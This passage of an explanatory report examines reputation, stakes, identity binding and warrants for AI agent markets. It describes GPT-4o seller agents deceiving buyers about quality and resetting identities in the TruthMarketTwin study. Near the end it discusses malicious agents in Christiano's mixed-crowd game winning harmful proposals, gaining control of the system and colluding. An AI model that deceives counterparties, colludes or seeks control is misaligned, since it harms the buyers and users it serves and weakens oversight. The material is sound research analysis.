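The last condition is that manipulating a score should cost more than it brings in. The median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the fee. The comparison is rough because an agent's income is not the same as what a cheat would gain from a better score. But a reviewer with no stake and a disposable wallet can lose only the fee, so a gain of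 even one cent would more than cover a false rating on Base.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

A new wallet normally needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay the fee for a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced who had first sent each reviewer that currency. If several reviewers shared a source, the researchers treated them as one coordinated group and flagged them all as Sybil. They also merged groups on different chains when the same wallet had funded both.

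On Ethereum, this method flagged most reviewers, but they had given less than half of the feedback, and most rated agents still had a score after that feedback was removed. On the other two chains, flagged reviewers had given about 95% of the feedback, and most rated agents were left without a score. An appendix to the study gives the share of agents left without a score as 15.8% on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, cites these figures, which differ from the study's main figures by up to six percentage points but show the same pattern.

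Some groups' behavior is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a rating of 100. All but one of the wallets then stopped making transactions.

The largest group on BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder, posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback on that chain. The ratings were almost certainly automated, but their purpose is more puzzling, because 73% of the scores were exactly 70, an odd score to choose when faking ratings for a client.

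Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 7 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 10.3 on BNB Smart Chain and 9 on Base. Some of the wallets that left flagged feedback may have been attacking competitors. Others may belong to automated rating services that spread their work over many wallets. Those services' ratings could be sincere, but the average would still count one service's opinion many times.

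Wallets that got their money from the same source don't necessarily have the same owner. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, and the standard's designers encourage services to pay the fees for their users' reviews, so the method could flag honest strangers as a coordinated group. Xiong and colleagues excluded contracts as a source of money, which would remove some shared services. But they don't mention excluding wallets that belong to exchanges or sponsors, and they give no error rate.

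The method can miss Sybil identities as well. It did not cover the 80 wallets on Base because their money had come through a contract. The researchers identified the wallets' operator only by examining those payments separately. Anyone who funds wallets from unrelated sources would also escape detection.

Xiong and colleagues found 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment they could locate on the blockchain. In their breakdown of the feedback by type of evidence, 770 ratings on Base claimed some proof of payment, and only 57 of these came from reviewers without a flag, so at least 612 of the 669 came from flagged reviewers. They conclude that a claimed proof of payment is no sign of a genuine review, since reviewers can enter whatever they like. The payments cited in the 669 ratings did happen, though, and the published figures don't show whether the reviewers were honest customers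 with a common funder, whether they cited other people's payments, or whether one party paid itself through a second wallet.

The researchers flagged about 2,780 of the 3,073 reviewers on Base as coordinated. Even if half of those flags were wrong, coordinated reviewers would still make up 45% of all reviewers there. The share of agents left without feedback once flagged reviewers are excluded is less certain, because it depends on which flags are wrong. On BNB Smart Chain the average reviewer rated 57 agents, so clearing one reviewer could restore ratings to dozens of them.

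### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- Adopt a single test that separates working agents from reserved numbers, and hide inactive agents from searches.
- Give each label a fixed unit and range, and add one overall rating on a common scale.
- Replace the average with a median or a similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
- Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least count ratings with and without such evidence separately.
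- Make influence over a score more expensive as the money at stake rises, for instance with a deposit that a dishonest reviewer can lose.
- Provide a standard Sybil filter that caps the combined influence of wallets with the same funder or the same verified owner.

They have not built or tested these changes. Fixed ranges and a median look straightforward to implement, and some developers have already made partial changes. Nuwa, a modified version of the contracts, limits values to between 0 and 100. Helixa, a service on Base, calculates its own score instead of using the registry's average.

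Evidence of payment would make a false rating more expensive, but perhaps still cheap. Nearly all the payments the researchers traced from ratings went through one escrow service that charges fees. A party that hired its own agent would get back everything except those fees. If they came to 5%, a false rating with a genuine receipt for a $1 job would cost about $0.05, up from $0.0027.

The last two recommendations could also drive away honest reviewers. ERC-8004 pays nobody for feedback, so requiring a deposit would give customers even less reason to leave any. If the Sybil filter relied only on funding sources, it could count thousands of customers of one exchange as a single reviewer. Checking each reviewer's identity would avoid this, but reviewers would then have to trust whoever ran the check.

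Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper in response to the team's comments, which they don't report. The standard's designers had already conceded in its text that Sybil identities could inflate the reputation of fake agents. They meant to make ratings public in a common format, and expected other services to work out which reviewers to trust. In the revised paper, Xiong and colleagues accept that this was the intention but note that no system for judging reviewers had yet emerged, which leaves buyers in much the same position as if the omission had been accidental.

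### The missing Validation Registry

The Validation Registry was meant to provide stronger evidence than customers' ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on any of the three chains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) excludes it because it held no meaningful data. Quicknode's reference page *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), updated on 26 April, lists it only on test networks, where transactions involve no real money. At the time, a working group was still finishing the method for hardware-based checks.

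Singh reports that by September 2026 the developers had withdrawn the Validation registry for rework and left it out of the official set of contracts. The Identity and Reputation registries had spread to more than twenty networks. The standard was still a draft and could change again.

Developers who want independent checks have to arrange them with a particular provider. On the standard's official discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, the builders of AgentChain say they already run a system for such checks on Base. A worker deposits collateral before it returns a result, and anyone watching can dispute the result for a limited time. The system narrows the dispute to a single step of the computation, and whoever is wrong about that step loses money. This suits a calculation that another computer can repeat exactly, but it would not show whether a supplier had moved since the agent checked its address.

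### Flaws of the registry and flaws of reputation

Many of the findings by Xiong and colleagues concern ERC-8004 rather than reputation systems in general. A marketplace can put all its ratings on one scale, use a median, accept reviews only from buyers and wait until it has real customers. The median income of $0.70 suggests that there was little genuine trade on Base to review, so the study can't show how the registry would perform in a busy market. The study also doesn't establish that the false scores did any damage, since the researchers did not examine whether anyone hired an agent because of its score or lost money by doing so.

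Free identities are a more general problem, and paying reviewers for agreeing with one another, as Jurca and Faltings proposed, would not solve it. If the flags are broadly right, coordinated wallets wrote nearly all the feedback on BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the scheme could have paid those wallets for agreeing with one another.

The standard recommends that buyers count only reviewers they have reason to trust. A buyer who does this can ignore any number of Sybil wallets, but it must first find trusted reviewers who have rated the agent it wants to hire. Across the three chains, only about 5,500 agents, or 3% of those registered, had any ratings left after Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings. The buyer would often find no information about an agent, just as it would for an honest newcomer.

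A buyer can't tell from even a careful score how much money it can safely risk, so *AgentValve* suggests limiting the payment instead of trying to perfect the score. In this proposal, agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a group of Sybil identities can't increase the amount it receives from honest agents by adding members or vouching for itself. If honest agents have extended trust worth $50 to such a group, adding a thousand new wallets would not raise that amount. An honest newcomer whom nobody knows would face the same limit and would have to find someone willing to take the first risk.

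## Stakes when an identity can be thrown away

A bad record does little to deter an agent that can start again under another name. In the example from the first section, an agent could gain 100 by cheating, had an even chance of getting caught, and would lose future business worth 150 if caught. A stake of more than 50 was enough to deter it. Now suppose that a new identity costs 5 and restores all of that business. The loss V falls from 150 to 5, and the condition becomes 0.5 × (S + 5) > 100, so the stake S must exceed 195, almost twice what the agent could gain by cheating.

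Customers are usually warier of strangers than this, so a new identity restores only part of the lost business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses a mathematical model to find when the remaining loss is enough to keep an agent honest. One of the paper's main examples is ERC-8004, which gives every agent a lasting number but doesn't stop its owner from registering another.

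### How a record brings in business

The model covers a single agent, whose reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. F is the agent's average score, and M is the maturity of its record, which measures how much recent evidence supports that score. In every period, F moves part of the way towards the latest feedback and M moves part of the way towards the agent's current level of activity, so older evidence gradually loses weight.

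The amount of business an agent handles, v, depends on both its score, F, and its maturity, M. An agent with a perfect score but no history gets no customers, and neither does one with a long history of terrible work. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.4 gets 60% of the maximum business. A new identity starts at 0.01 on both and gets 1%.

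An honest agent also chooses how much effort to put in. Effort costs money immediately, while the better feedback it earns brings in more business only later. An agent can instead cheat and keep a large share of what its customers have entrusted to it in that period. It then either continues under its old name with a lower score or returns under a new name.

### When honesty pays

Let f be the agent's fee per dollar of business, and θ the share of the business it can steal. A new identity costs k. The stake is s for each dollar of business, and tying up a dollar of stake costs the agent a in every period. Effort q costs c(q). A dollar next period is worth β today, and W is the value of everything the agent can expect to earn from a given record onwards. An agent that would return under a new identity stays honest if

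fv − asv − c(q) + βW(next record) ≥ (θ − s)v − k + βW(new identity),

with q at whatever level makes the left side largest. On the left are the agent's fees, minus the costs of its stake and its effort, plus the value of the record it will have next period. On the right is what it can steal after losing its stake, minus the price of a new identity, plus the value of starting again.

A better reputation gives an agent both more to lose and more to steal, because it brings more customers. Gatta and colleagues' baseline has a fee of 6%, a theft of 70% and a new identity that costs 5% of the maximum business. For an example in dollars, suppose the maximum is $1,000 a period, β is 0.9 and an honest agent's record stays the same. The example leaves out effort and stakes for now.

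An agent that handles $250 a period earns $15 in fees each period, which is worth $150 today. If it cheats, it takes $175, pays $50 for a new identity and starts again with a future worth about $5, for a total of about $130, so it does better by staying honest. An agent that handles $1,000 a period has honest fees worth $600 today, but it can steal $700 and have about $655 after the same replacement and restart, so it cheats even though it has four times as much honest income to lose.

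In this simplified case, and without a stake, reputation increases the temptation to cheat whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β), meaning that one theft brings in more than all future fees on the same business are worth. If the $1,000 agent is more patient, with a β of 0.95, its future fees are worth $1,200, while cheating still brings in only about $660. Frequent custom has the same effect as patience in the model, because the next fee arrives sooner.

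Gatta and colleagues prove that a better or more mature record never makes an agent worse off. They also prove the rule about rising temptation, but only for records that change slowly. For faster changes they solved the model numerically. When each period's feedback moved the score only 0.1% of the way to the new rating, the numerical boundary between honesty and cheating almost matched the formula. As that figure rose towards 20%, the boundary moved further from the formula, and a better reputation increased temptation for some records and reduced it for others. The parameters are illustrative, so the model can't predict how many agents in a real market would cheat. But it explains why the sellers in Kerr and Cohen's simulation found it profitable to build a good reputation on small sales and then cheat on large ones.

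### Keeping the old name or buying a new one

An agent that cheats doesn't have to change its identity. In the numerical examples, cheating under the old identity has the same effect as a single rating of zero. Suppose each rating has a weight of 10% and an agent has 0.9 for both score and maturity. Its score drops to 0.81, while its maturity rises slightly because it has been active. Its business falls from 90% to about 86% of the maximum. Under a new identity, it would get 1%.

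A forced restart is therefore the heavier punishment for an established agent. Gatta and colleagues prove this assuming that the value of each possible record doesn't depend on which punishment the platform uses. In reality it would, and they have only numerical results for that case. In those results, forced restarts generally left fewer records at which an agent gained by cheating.

A cheat will therefore prefer its old name until customers learn enough to abandon it, which makes re-entry more of a fallback than a first choice. But the option of a new name limits how much any reputation system can punish an agent, because no evidence can leave it worse off than a newcomer who has paid for a new identity.

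A platform can increase that loss by giving newcomers less business, but this also hurts honest newcomers. In the dollar example, a newcomer gets $10 of business a period. If it got $100, an agent could earn more by cheating repeatedly than by working honestly. Each period it could pay $50 for a new identity and steal $70, making $20, compared with $6 in honest fees.

### What a stake costs an honest agent

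In the model, an agent puts up a stake equal to a fixed share of the business it handles, and loses the whole stake if it cheats. For the $1,000 agent, cheating was worth about $55 more than honesty. If tying up money costs 3% a period, a stake of about $79 removes that advantage. The stake can be this small because the agent also has a reputation to lose. If only the current period counted, the stake would have to be about $608.

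A stake would also let the platform treat newcomers better. If newcomers got $100 of business instead of $10, a stake of 14.5% would make honesty more profitable than cheating, both for them and for the $1,000 agent. The platform can require larger stakes or be more suspicious of newcomers, but either would burden honest agents.

Agents that never cheat still bear the cost of the stake, since they have to borrow the money or give up what it would have earned elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues also prove that among agents that stay honest, a larger stake never increases effort and may reduce it, because the cost of the stake makes extra business less profitable and a better reputation less worth working for. They recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating. Platforms could reduce the cost by paying interest on stakes or accepting tokens that have few other uses, though a token that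 nobody else wants may not be worth much to a victim.

A larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business if holding the stake is expensive enough. This happens when a is greater than 1 − β, which means that holding a dollar of stake indefinitely costs more than losing it once. Gatta and colleagues prove that this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat if the agent's record stays fixed and honest work remains profitable after the cost of the stake. They leave larger stakes for later work.

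Stakes might also keep small or new agents out of the market. The model can't show this, because it has only one agent, which is already trading. A stake proportional to business is small for a newcomer, about $0.79 on business of $10. But if every agent had to deposit a flat $79, that newcomer would lose $2.37 a period by tying up the money and earn only $0.60 in fees. Its owner would need enough money to cover the losses until the business grew. A dishonest owner with plenty of money could easily pay the same deposit, so a flat deposit partly selects for wealth.

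Proportional stakes require the platform to know how much an agent could steal, and the price of a job may be a poor guide. An agent hired for a $10 job might come across a password that protects thousands of dollars. A stake large enough to cover that risk would exclude most newcomers, so keeping the password away from the agent would probably be better.

### Proving the breach

All these figures assume that a cheating agent always loses its stake. The deterrence condition includes a probability of detection, but the model does not, and adding one changes the results greatly.

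Suppose the $1,000 agent abandons its name after cheating but loses its stake only if someone proves the breach. If proof is certain, a stake of $79 is enough to deter it. If the chance of proof is 50%, the stake has to be about $273, and at 40%, about $539. At 30% no practical stake works, because one large enough to deter the agent would cost more to hold than the agent earns in fees. An agent whose cheating nobody exposes could also keep using its old name, which would make cheating even more profitable.

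A stake can turn an honest agent into a cheat when detection is weak. For an agent that handles $400 a period, honest fees are worth $240 and cheating is worth about $235, so it stays honest without a stake. If the agent must post an $80 stake and a cheat has only a 10% chance of losing it, cheating becomes the better choice. The honest agent bears the cost of the stake every period, which reduces the value of honesty to $216. A cheat expects to lose only $8, so cheating is still worth about $227. Gatta and colleagues' proof that stakes never have this effect depends on punishment being certain.

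A platform therefore needs a way to settle disputes before it asks for deposits. In the earlier example of the suppliers' addresses, a platform that slashed the seller's stake for every wrong result would punish honest mistakes, while one that required proof of intent would rarely slash anyone. ERC-8183, a draft standard for paying agents through escrow, leaves this decision to an evaluator, who accepts or rejects the work and so determines who gets the money. Both sides then depend on the evaluator's honesty and competence. The decision is easier when the deposit backs one precise claim rather than an agent's conduct in general.

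### Binding an agent to its principal

A platform can also make identities harder to throw away. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or the agent's actions. The paper compares this to licence plates, which connect a car to a person through a registry without displaying that person's name.

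Each running copy of an agent would also have its own identifier, since two copies of the same program can have different users and behave differently. The identifier could link to the verified principal and to certificates showing, for example, which tools the agent can use or how closely people supervise it. If an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, the identifier could connect their actions to the agent that created them. An ordinary login token can't do this, because it works with only one service.

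If binding makes a bad record follow the principal to every new agent, V in the running example returns to 150 and a stake of just over 50 is enough again. If a court can also make the principal repay the 100, the expected loss without any stake is 0.5 × (150 + 100) = 125, which is more than the gain. An honest newcomer with a verified principal might then need no deposit. Liability can also exceed any deposit an agent could reasonably make in advance, so it is better suited to rare but serious harm.

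These advantages depend on the principal being harder to replace than the agent. A company can also be disposable if someone can set it up cheaply and leave it with no assets. A fraudster may pay someone for the use of their name, or steal an identifier. Even a genuine principal may live in a country where the victim can't sue, and few people would sue anyone over a $1 job. The victim must also prove the breach, and the named principal may be innocent if a malicious skill has hijacked the agent.

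Certificates need particular care because dishonest parties have the strongest reason to seek them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified the privacy policies of websites. Later research found that the company often hadn't done the checks it claimed. Another study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

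Chan and colleagues propose two remedies: channels for agents to report incidents, and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. Reports are more useful when the victim can give an identifier, and verified reporters would have more reason not to file false ones. Rollbacks could reverse a payment or withdraw a harmful message before other agents read it. Unlike slashing, a successful rollback helps the victim directly and deprives the cheat of its gain. But rollbacks cannot recover a secret that someone has already copied, and principals may supervise their agents less carefully if mistakes are easy to reverse. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with a premium and with the user paying part of the cost.

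### Privacy and openness

Identity binding requires somebody to collect personal information, which may leak. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can also endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make it harder to express new ideas. They don't think every use of agents should require identity binding. An agent's identifier can be sensitive even when it isn't tied to a person, because attackers who learned which services the agent often used could plant malicious instructions there.

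Some of this harm is avoidable, because the other party usually needs to know only that a real person is responsible and that someone can find that person after a serious breach. An intermediary could hold the principal's name and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers identify customers for criminal investigations.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to divide this knowledge between two bodies in a national identity layer for agents in China. The Ministry of Public Security's identity service checks each person once and knows their real identity. The second body knows which agents belong to the person behind a reference number, so neither body's records alone connect an agent to a name. The principal must deliberately add each agent but doesn't need a new identity check. The paper acknowledges that a single check protects less against people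 who lend their names than a check for every agent would.

This arrangement could work well against re-entry. The second body can see that two agents have the same principal, so in theory a bad record could follow that principal without anyone revealing a name. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) has a similar aim but uses a blockchain. A principal passes an identity check designed to keep personal details private, and a contract then records each of the principal's agents under one account. The Chinese design protects privacy only if the two bodies keep their records apart, since a government that could combine them could identify the person behind any agent.

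Identification can also let businesses track an agent's principal. Indicio, which sells digital credentials, argues that an agent that shows the same key everywhere reveals where its principal goes. It also argues that if businesses check agents against a central list instead, whoever runs the list sees every use and can charge for it, and a failure of the list could stop all the agents on it. These arguments, reported in Biometric Update's *Indicio*, help to sell Indicio's product, but they are still reasonable warnings for a platform that wants to replace throwaway names with a single permanent one.

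An open platform would be less open if it accepted only agents with verified principals. People without the right documents could not register, nor could developers with good reasons to stay anonymous. Whoever issued the documents would in effect decide who could trade. As a compromise, the platform could require verification only above a certain level of risk and let unverified agents take small jobs with a deposit. It would then have to watch for principals who split one large risk among many identities.

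### Know-your-agent schemes in late 2026

"Know your customer" rules require banks to check who their customers are. By 2026, companies and researchers were calling similar checks on agents "know your agent". *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists five checks, which cover questions such as who is behind the agent, what it is able and allowed to do, and who can stop it or correct its actions. The principal remains legally accountable.

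Most of the official work was still limited to principles and drafts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026. It received about 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said standards were normally much more mature when NIST began this kind of work. The respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, but more wanted to adapt them.

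On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be limited, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledged existing standards and technology did not yet fully meet all ten. NIST's demonstrations and final practice guide were still to come.

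The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was working on a protocol called Web Bot Auth. An agent using it signs its requests so that a website can verify which provider runs the agent. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* points out that the signature does not show whether the user authorised a particular action. A cheated buyer could therefore learn from the signature which company ran the agent, but not which of that company's customers was responsible.

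At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, two working groups and an exploratory session on tracing delegated actions all discussed how to identify agents. After attending, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why people need to identify agents at all, and what doing so would mean for those the agents act for. Chan and colleagues had raised much the same issue in 2025 by asking when an identifier should reveal the user.

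Industry bodies were at a similar point. In April, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a new name, Know Your Agent Operating System, for an identity framework donated to the foundation. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for passwordless login. His September article for the World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), called for verifiable identities, clear limits on what each agent may do, and a real person who can withdraw its authority. He described the industry as still converging on shared standards.

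Companies had moved faster than the standards bodies. Agent platforms and security products increasingly issued their own identifiers, each in a different format, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). If platforms can't recognise one another's identifiers, a principal with a bad record on one platform can start afresh on another.

Some agents will never identify themselves. Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital warns that an agent working through a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. An agent platform can refuse unregistered agents, but an ordinary website often can't tell that a visitor is an agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) therefore recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result. These limits reduce what an agent can gain by cheating,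 whoever runs it.

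## Money behind individual claims

A seller can also back a single statement with a deposit, a guarantee called a warrant. Suppose an agent states that it compared 500 suppliers' addresses with the official company register on 1 October. It gets its deposit back unless a buyer shows that the statement is false.

Suppose the false claim would earn the seller 20, and a buyer has a 0.4 chance of challenging it successfully. With a warrant of W, lying costs the seller 0.4W on average, so it doesn't pay when

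0.4W > 20,

which means that W must exceed 50. This is the deterrence condition with no future business to lose, so the warrant works even against a seller that plans to abandon its name the next day. A seller that makes ten false claims also has to deposit ten warrants, whereas a fixed general stake would have to cover all ten claims.

The chance of 0.4 depends on a buyer noticing the lie and a judge agreeing. It would be 0.4 if, for example, buyers notice half of all lies and the judge upholds 80% of justified challenges. If the judge upheld all of them, a warrant of just over 40 would be enough. But judges can also rule against honest sellers. If an honest claim has a 10% chance of losing a challenge, lying raises the risk of losing the warrant by only 0.3, so the warrant has to exceed about 67. An honest seller would then lose almost 7 per claim on average, and might do better to offer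 no warrant.

### A market where quality is hidden

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran each version of the market five times.

Sellers could make high-quality goods, which cost $4 and were worth $12 to a buyer, or low-quality goods, which cost $2 and were worth $4. The platform set the price at $8 for anything advertised as high quality and $3 for anything advertised as low. In the version with warrants, a round went like this:

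1. Each seller chose what to make, how to advertise it and whether to attach a warrant. The warrant on a high-quality claim was $8.
2. Buyers saw the claim, the price, the seller's ratings and whether there was a warrant, then decided what to buy.
3. Each buyer learned the true quality of its purchases and rated the sellers.
4. A buyer that had received low-quality goods under a warranted high-quality claim could pay $1 to challenge it. If the claim was false, the buyer received the seller's $8. If the claim was true, the buyer lost its $1.

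The other version had ratings but no warrants. The table shows what each kind of sale was worth to the two sides.

| Sale | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, advertised honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality advertised as high, no challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality advertised as high, successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

A lie earns the seller $2 more than an honest high-quality sale, so a warrant of $8 removes the advantage once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies. Buyers have good reason to challenge, since they pay $1 to collect $8.

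### What the sellers did

In the main comparison, warrants cut deceptive sales from 12.8% of the total to 3.0%. Sellers' combined profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625 per run, and buyers' combined gain rose from $776 to $1,485. Lei and colleagues then repeated the comparison after posting messages to the sellers about rising platform fees, a price war or an overdue loan. These are the average numbers of deceptive sales per run:

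| Message to sellers | Reputation only | Reputation and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 of 357.0 | 14.0 of 461.6 |
| Rising fees | 7.4 of 481.2 | 0 of 446.2 |
| Price war | 9.8 of 479.4 | 8.0 of 526.2 |
| Overdue loan | 9.6 of 444.0 | 1.0 of 453.6 |

Warrants made little difference when a message announced a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest this was because the price war reduced the profit from honest sales. But the platform still set the prices, so the announcement did not actually reduce that profit.

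The sellers also wrote out their reasoning before acting, and the researchers used software to sort these texts by topic. With reputation alone, sellers wrote mostly about recovering from bad ratings, though a smaller group of texts was about risky ways to make quick money. Deception became a more common topic in the last three rounds, when a bad rating had little time left to do harm. Human sellers seem to respond to the same incentive, since an earlier eBay study cited in the paper found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left. With warrants, sellers wrote mainly about which quality to make and how to advertise it truthfully, and deception did not become more common towards the end.

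Lei and colleagues conclude that enforcement changed how the sellers reasoned as well as what they did. That may be right, but sellers that lie less have fewer bad ratings to write about. The warrant market's instructions also told sellers they would keep all their profit if they advertised honestly, so it isn't surprising that they repeated the idea.

In separate runs with reputation alone, the researchers asked sellers every round whether they would exploit the weaknesses that Kerr and Cohen had identified in reputation systems. All the sellers said they would switch to low quality in a final round, and 63% of the answers favoured taking a new identity. But the questions were leading. When asking about new identities, the researchers told every seller, whatever its record, that fraud had earned it many bad reviews, and then offered it a clean start. The sellers' behaviour is better evidence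 than their answers. They reset their reputations about 11 times per run.

### How strong the evidence for warrants is

The reputation system in this market had almost no power over sellers, because buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale and a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. A seller could have made nine low-quality items a round, called them all high quality and earned $54, compared with $16 for honest high-quality goods. Lei and colleagues point out that purely self-interested sellers would have lied all the time. The GPT-4o sellers mostly didn't, perhaps partly because their instructions warned that buyers might not buy everything.

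Warrants were optional, and goods without one also sold, so a seller could lie without offering a warrant and keep the full $6. In the main comparison, 14 deceptive sales brought in $84, or $6 each, and the buyers' total includes no compensation. These figures match what would happen if every deceptive seller had done this. Either the liars offered no warrants, buyers didn't challenge the warrants, or the totals leave out the penalties, so the results don't show that anyone lost a warrant. They are consistent with sellers reading the rules and becoming more cautious, but a more capable model might have noticed that everything sold, with or without a warrant, and lied without offering one.

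Sales and profits were higher with warrants because sellers produced more. Lei and colleagues think warrants increased sales by making the claims credible, but buyers bought everything in both versions. By the paper's figures for costs and sales, sellers spent about 64% of their budgets with reputation alone and 92% with warrants. Resetting a reputation may have used up a seller's turn, which would explain part of the difference.

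Another problem is that deception varied widely without warrants. In the runs with the leading questions, sellers falsely advertised 26% of the goods they listed, about twice the share in the main comparison. In the runs with messages about money trouble, which the researchers expected to encourage lying, the share was only about 2%. These differences are as large as the effect of warrants in the main comparison, and five runs are too few to explain them.

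Two studies involving people make the main result more believable. Lei and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers, warrants reduced cheating and raised the profits of honest sellers. In another study, people who could attach warrants to what they shared passed on more true and less false information.

### Finding out the truth

In TruthMarketTwin, the program has access to the quality of every item, shows it to the buyer straight after the sale and settles each challenge correctly, so nobody has to judge disputes. A challenge costs only $1, and an honest seller can never lose one.

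The buyer of the 500 addresses would have to recheck some of them before it could suspect a lie. Precise wording makes the dispute easier to settle. Anyone with a dated copy of the register can test the claim that an address matched it on 1 October, but a judge can test little in "we checked every address carefully". A precise claim also covers less. If the seller copies an outdated address from the register, its claim is true, but the buyer's parcel will go to the wrong place.

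If judges can make mistakes, a reward for successful challenges also attracts false ones. With the fee of $1 and the reward of $8, a buyer would profit from challenging honest sellers if more than one in eight of those challenges succeeded. With a warrant of $50 and the same fee, the buyer would break even if one in 50 succeeded. Raising the fee to $10 would raise the break-even rate to one in five. But a cheated buyer with only a 15% chance of proving its case would then pay $10 for an expected return of $7.50, and would probably keep quiet.

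### Christiano's mixed crowd

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a game in which the user settles such disputes after hearing both sides. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, an undated post on the reference site Arbital, he imagines having ten programs, each about as capable as a person. One or two are probably helpful and the rest may be malicious, but the user can't tell which are which. The game is meant to get useful work out of the group anyway:

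1. Each agent starts with a budget of points. It runs slowly and in isolation, and can spend points on more computing power.
2. An agent proposes an action, such as an instruction for a robot, a message to the user or a change to the system itself. It claims that the user would approve, and estimates what the user would pay for the time it spent.
3. Any other agent can challenge the action or the estimate. The two agents argue, and the user decides who is right.
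4. If no challenge succeeds, the system carries out the action and pays the agent that proposed it. If a challenge succeeds, the system drops the action and pays the challenger at the proposer's expense.

Many more points may change hands during the argument. These payments resemble a warrant because the proposer loses points if its claim fails. However, the claim is about what the user would approve rather than a fact such as an item's quality.

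The arguments are the difficult part because they may be very frequent and complicated, the user wants to spend almost no time on them, and the agents may be extremely clever. Christiano suggests that agents bet points on what the user would believe after hearing both sides. The user could then concentrate on the claims the agents disagree about most.

Christiano says he doesn't know whether the game would work, but he guesses that it would if and only if the arguments did. If the arguments work, malicious agents that seriously interfere with helpful ones will probably lose points to the helpful ones.

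This is plausible when a short argument can settle the matter. Suppose an agent proposes to install a program, and a challenger points to a line in it that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. The user, or an expert the user trusts, can check that line. Checking is much harder if the proposal is a long investment plan and the flaw lies in how hundreds of assumptions fit together. Both agents may then sound convincing, and the user may side with the better speaker.

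Some simple arithmetic, which is not in Christiano's post, helps to test his condition. Suppose each side bets one point and the user rules correctly with probability a. A helpful agent that is in the right then gains

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

points per argument on average. If the user is right 80% of the time, it gains 0.6 points. At 50% it gains nothing, and at 40% it loses 0.2 points each time, until it can no longer afford to argue. So Christiano is right that the game fails if the arguments fail.

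But helpful agents can win points and still get little done. Suppose there are two helpful agents and eight malicious ones, and the user has an 80% chance of judging each argument correctly, independently of the others. If all eight malicious agents challenge a good proposal, it survives with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. For nine in ten good proposals to survive, the user would have to be right almost 99% of the time. The malicious agents lose points whenever they do this, so they can't continue forever, but the user may not want to wait for them to run out.

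Harmful proposals are a bigger worry. If both helpful agents challenge one, it gets through only when the user is wrong twice, which happens 4% of the time. A malicious agent with enough points for 17 attempts therefore has an even chance of getting at least one through. If the action gives that agent control of the system, it has no further use for points. The user's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since a misleading argument that works once will probably work again. When the stakes are high, the helpful agents' arguments therefore have to work nearly every time, not just most of the time.

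Christiano would let agents propose changes to the rules during play. An honest agent that noticed a way to manipulate the game could suggest a fix, if it had enough points to make its case. This could correct a flaw in the payments. It would not help much if the arguments themselves were unreliable, because the user would have to judge the fix by the same kind of argument, and malicious agents could propose changes too.

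He also considers using the arguments to find out which agents are helpful, so the user could get rid of the others. He notes that this may be very hard, because there may be no agent that is helpful in every situation, or a helpful agent may have no easy way to show that it is. The game avoids the question by judging one action at a time.

Christiano thinks the same game might work with agents that care only about points, but that collusion then becomes a significant concern. Two agents could agree never to challenge each other's inflated bills. A third agent could profit by exposing them, unless the same party runs all three. On an open platform, a free starting budget would also give points to every new Sybil identity, so the platform would have to make agents buy or earn their points.

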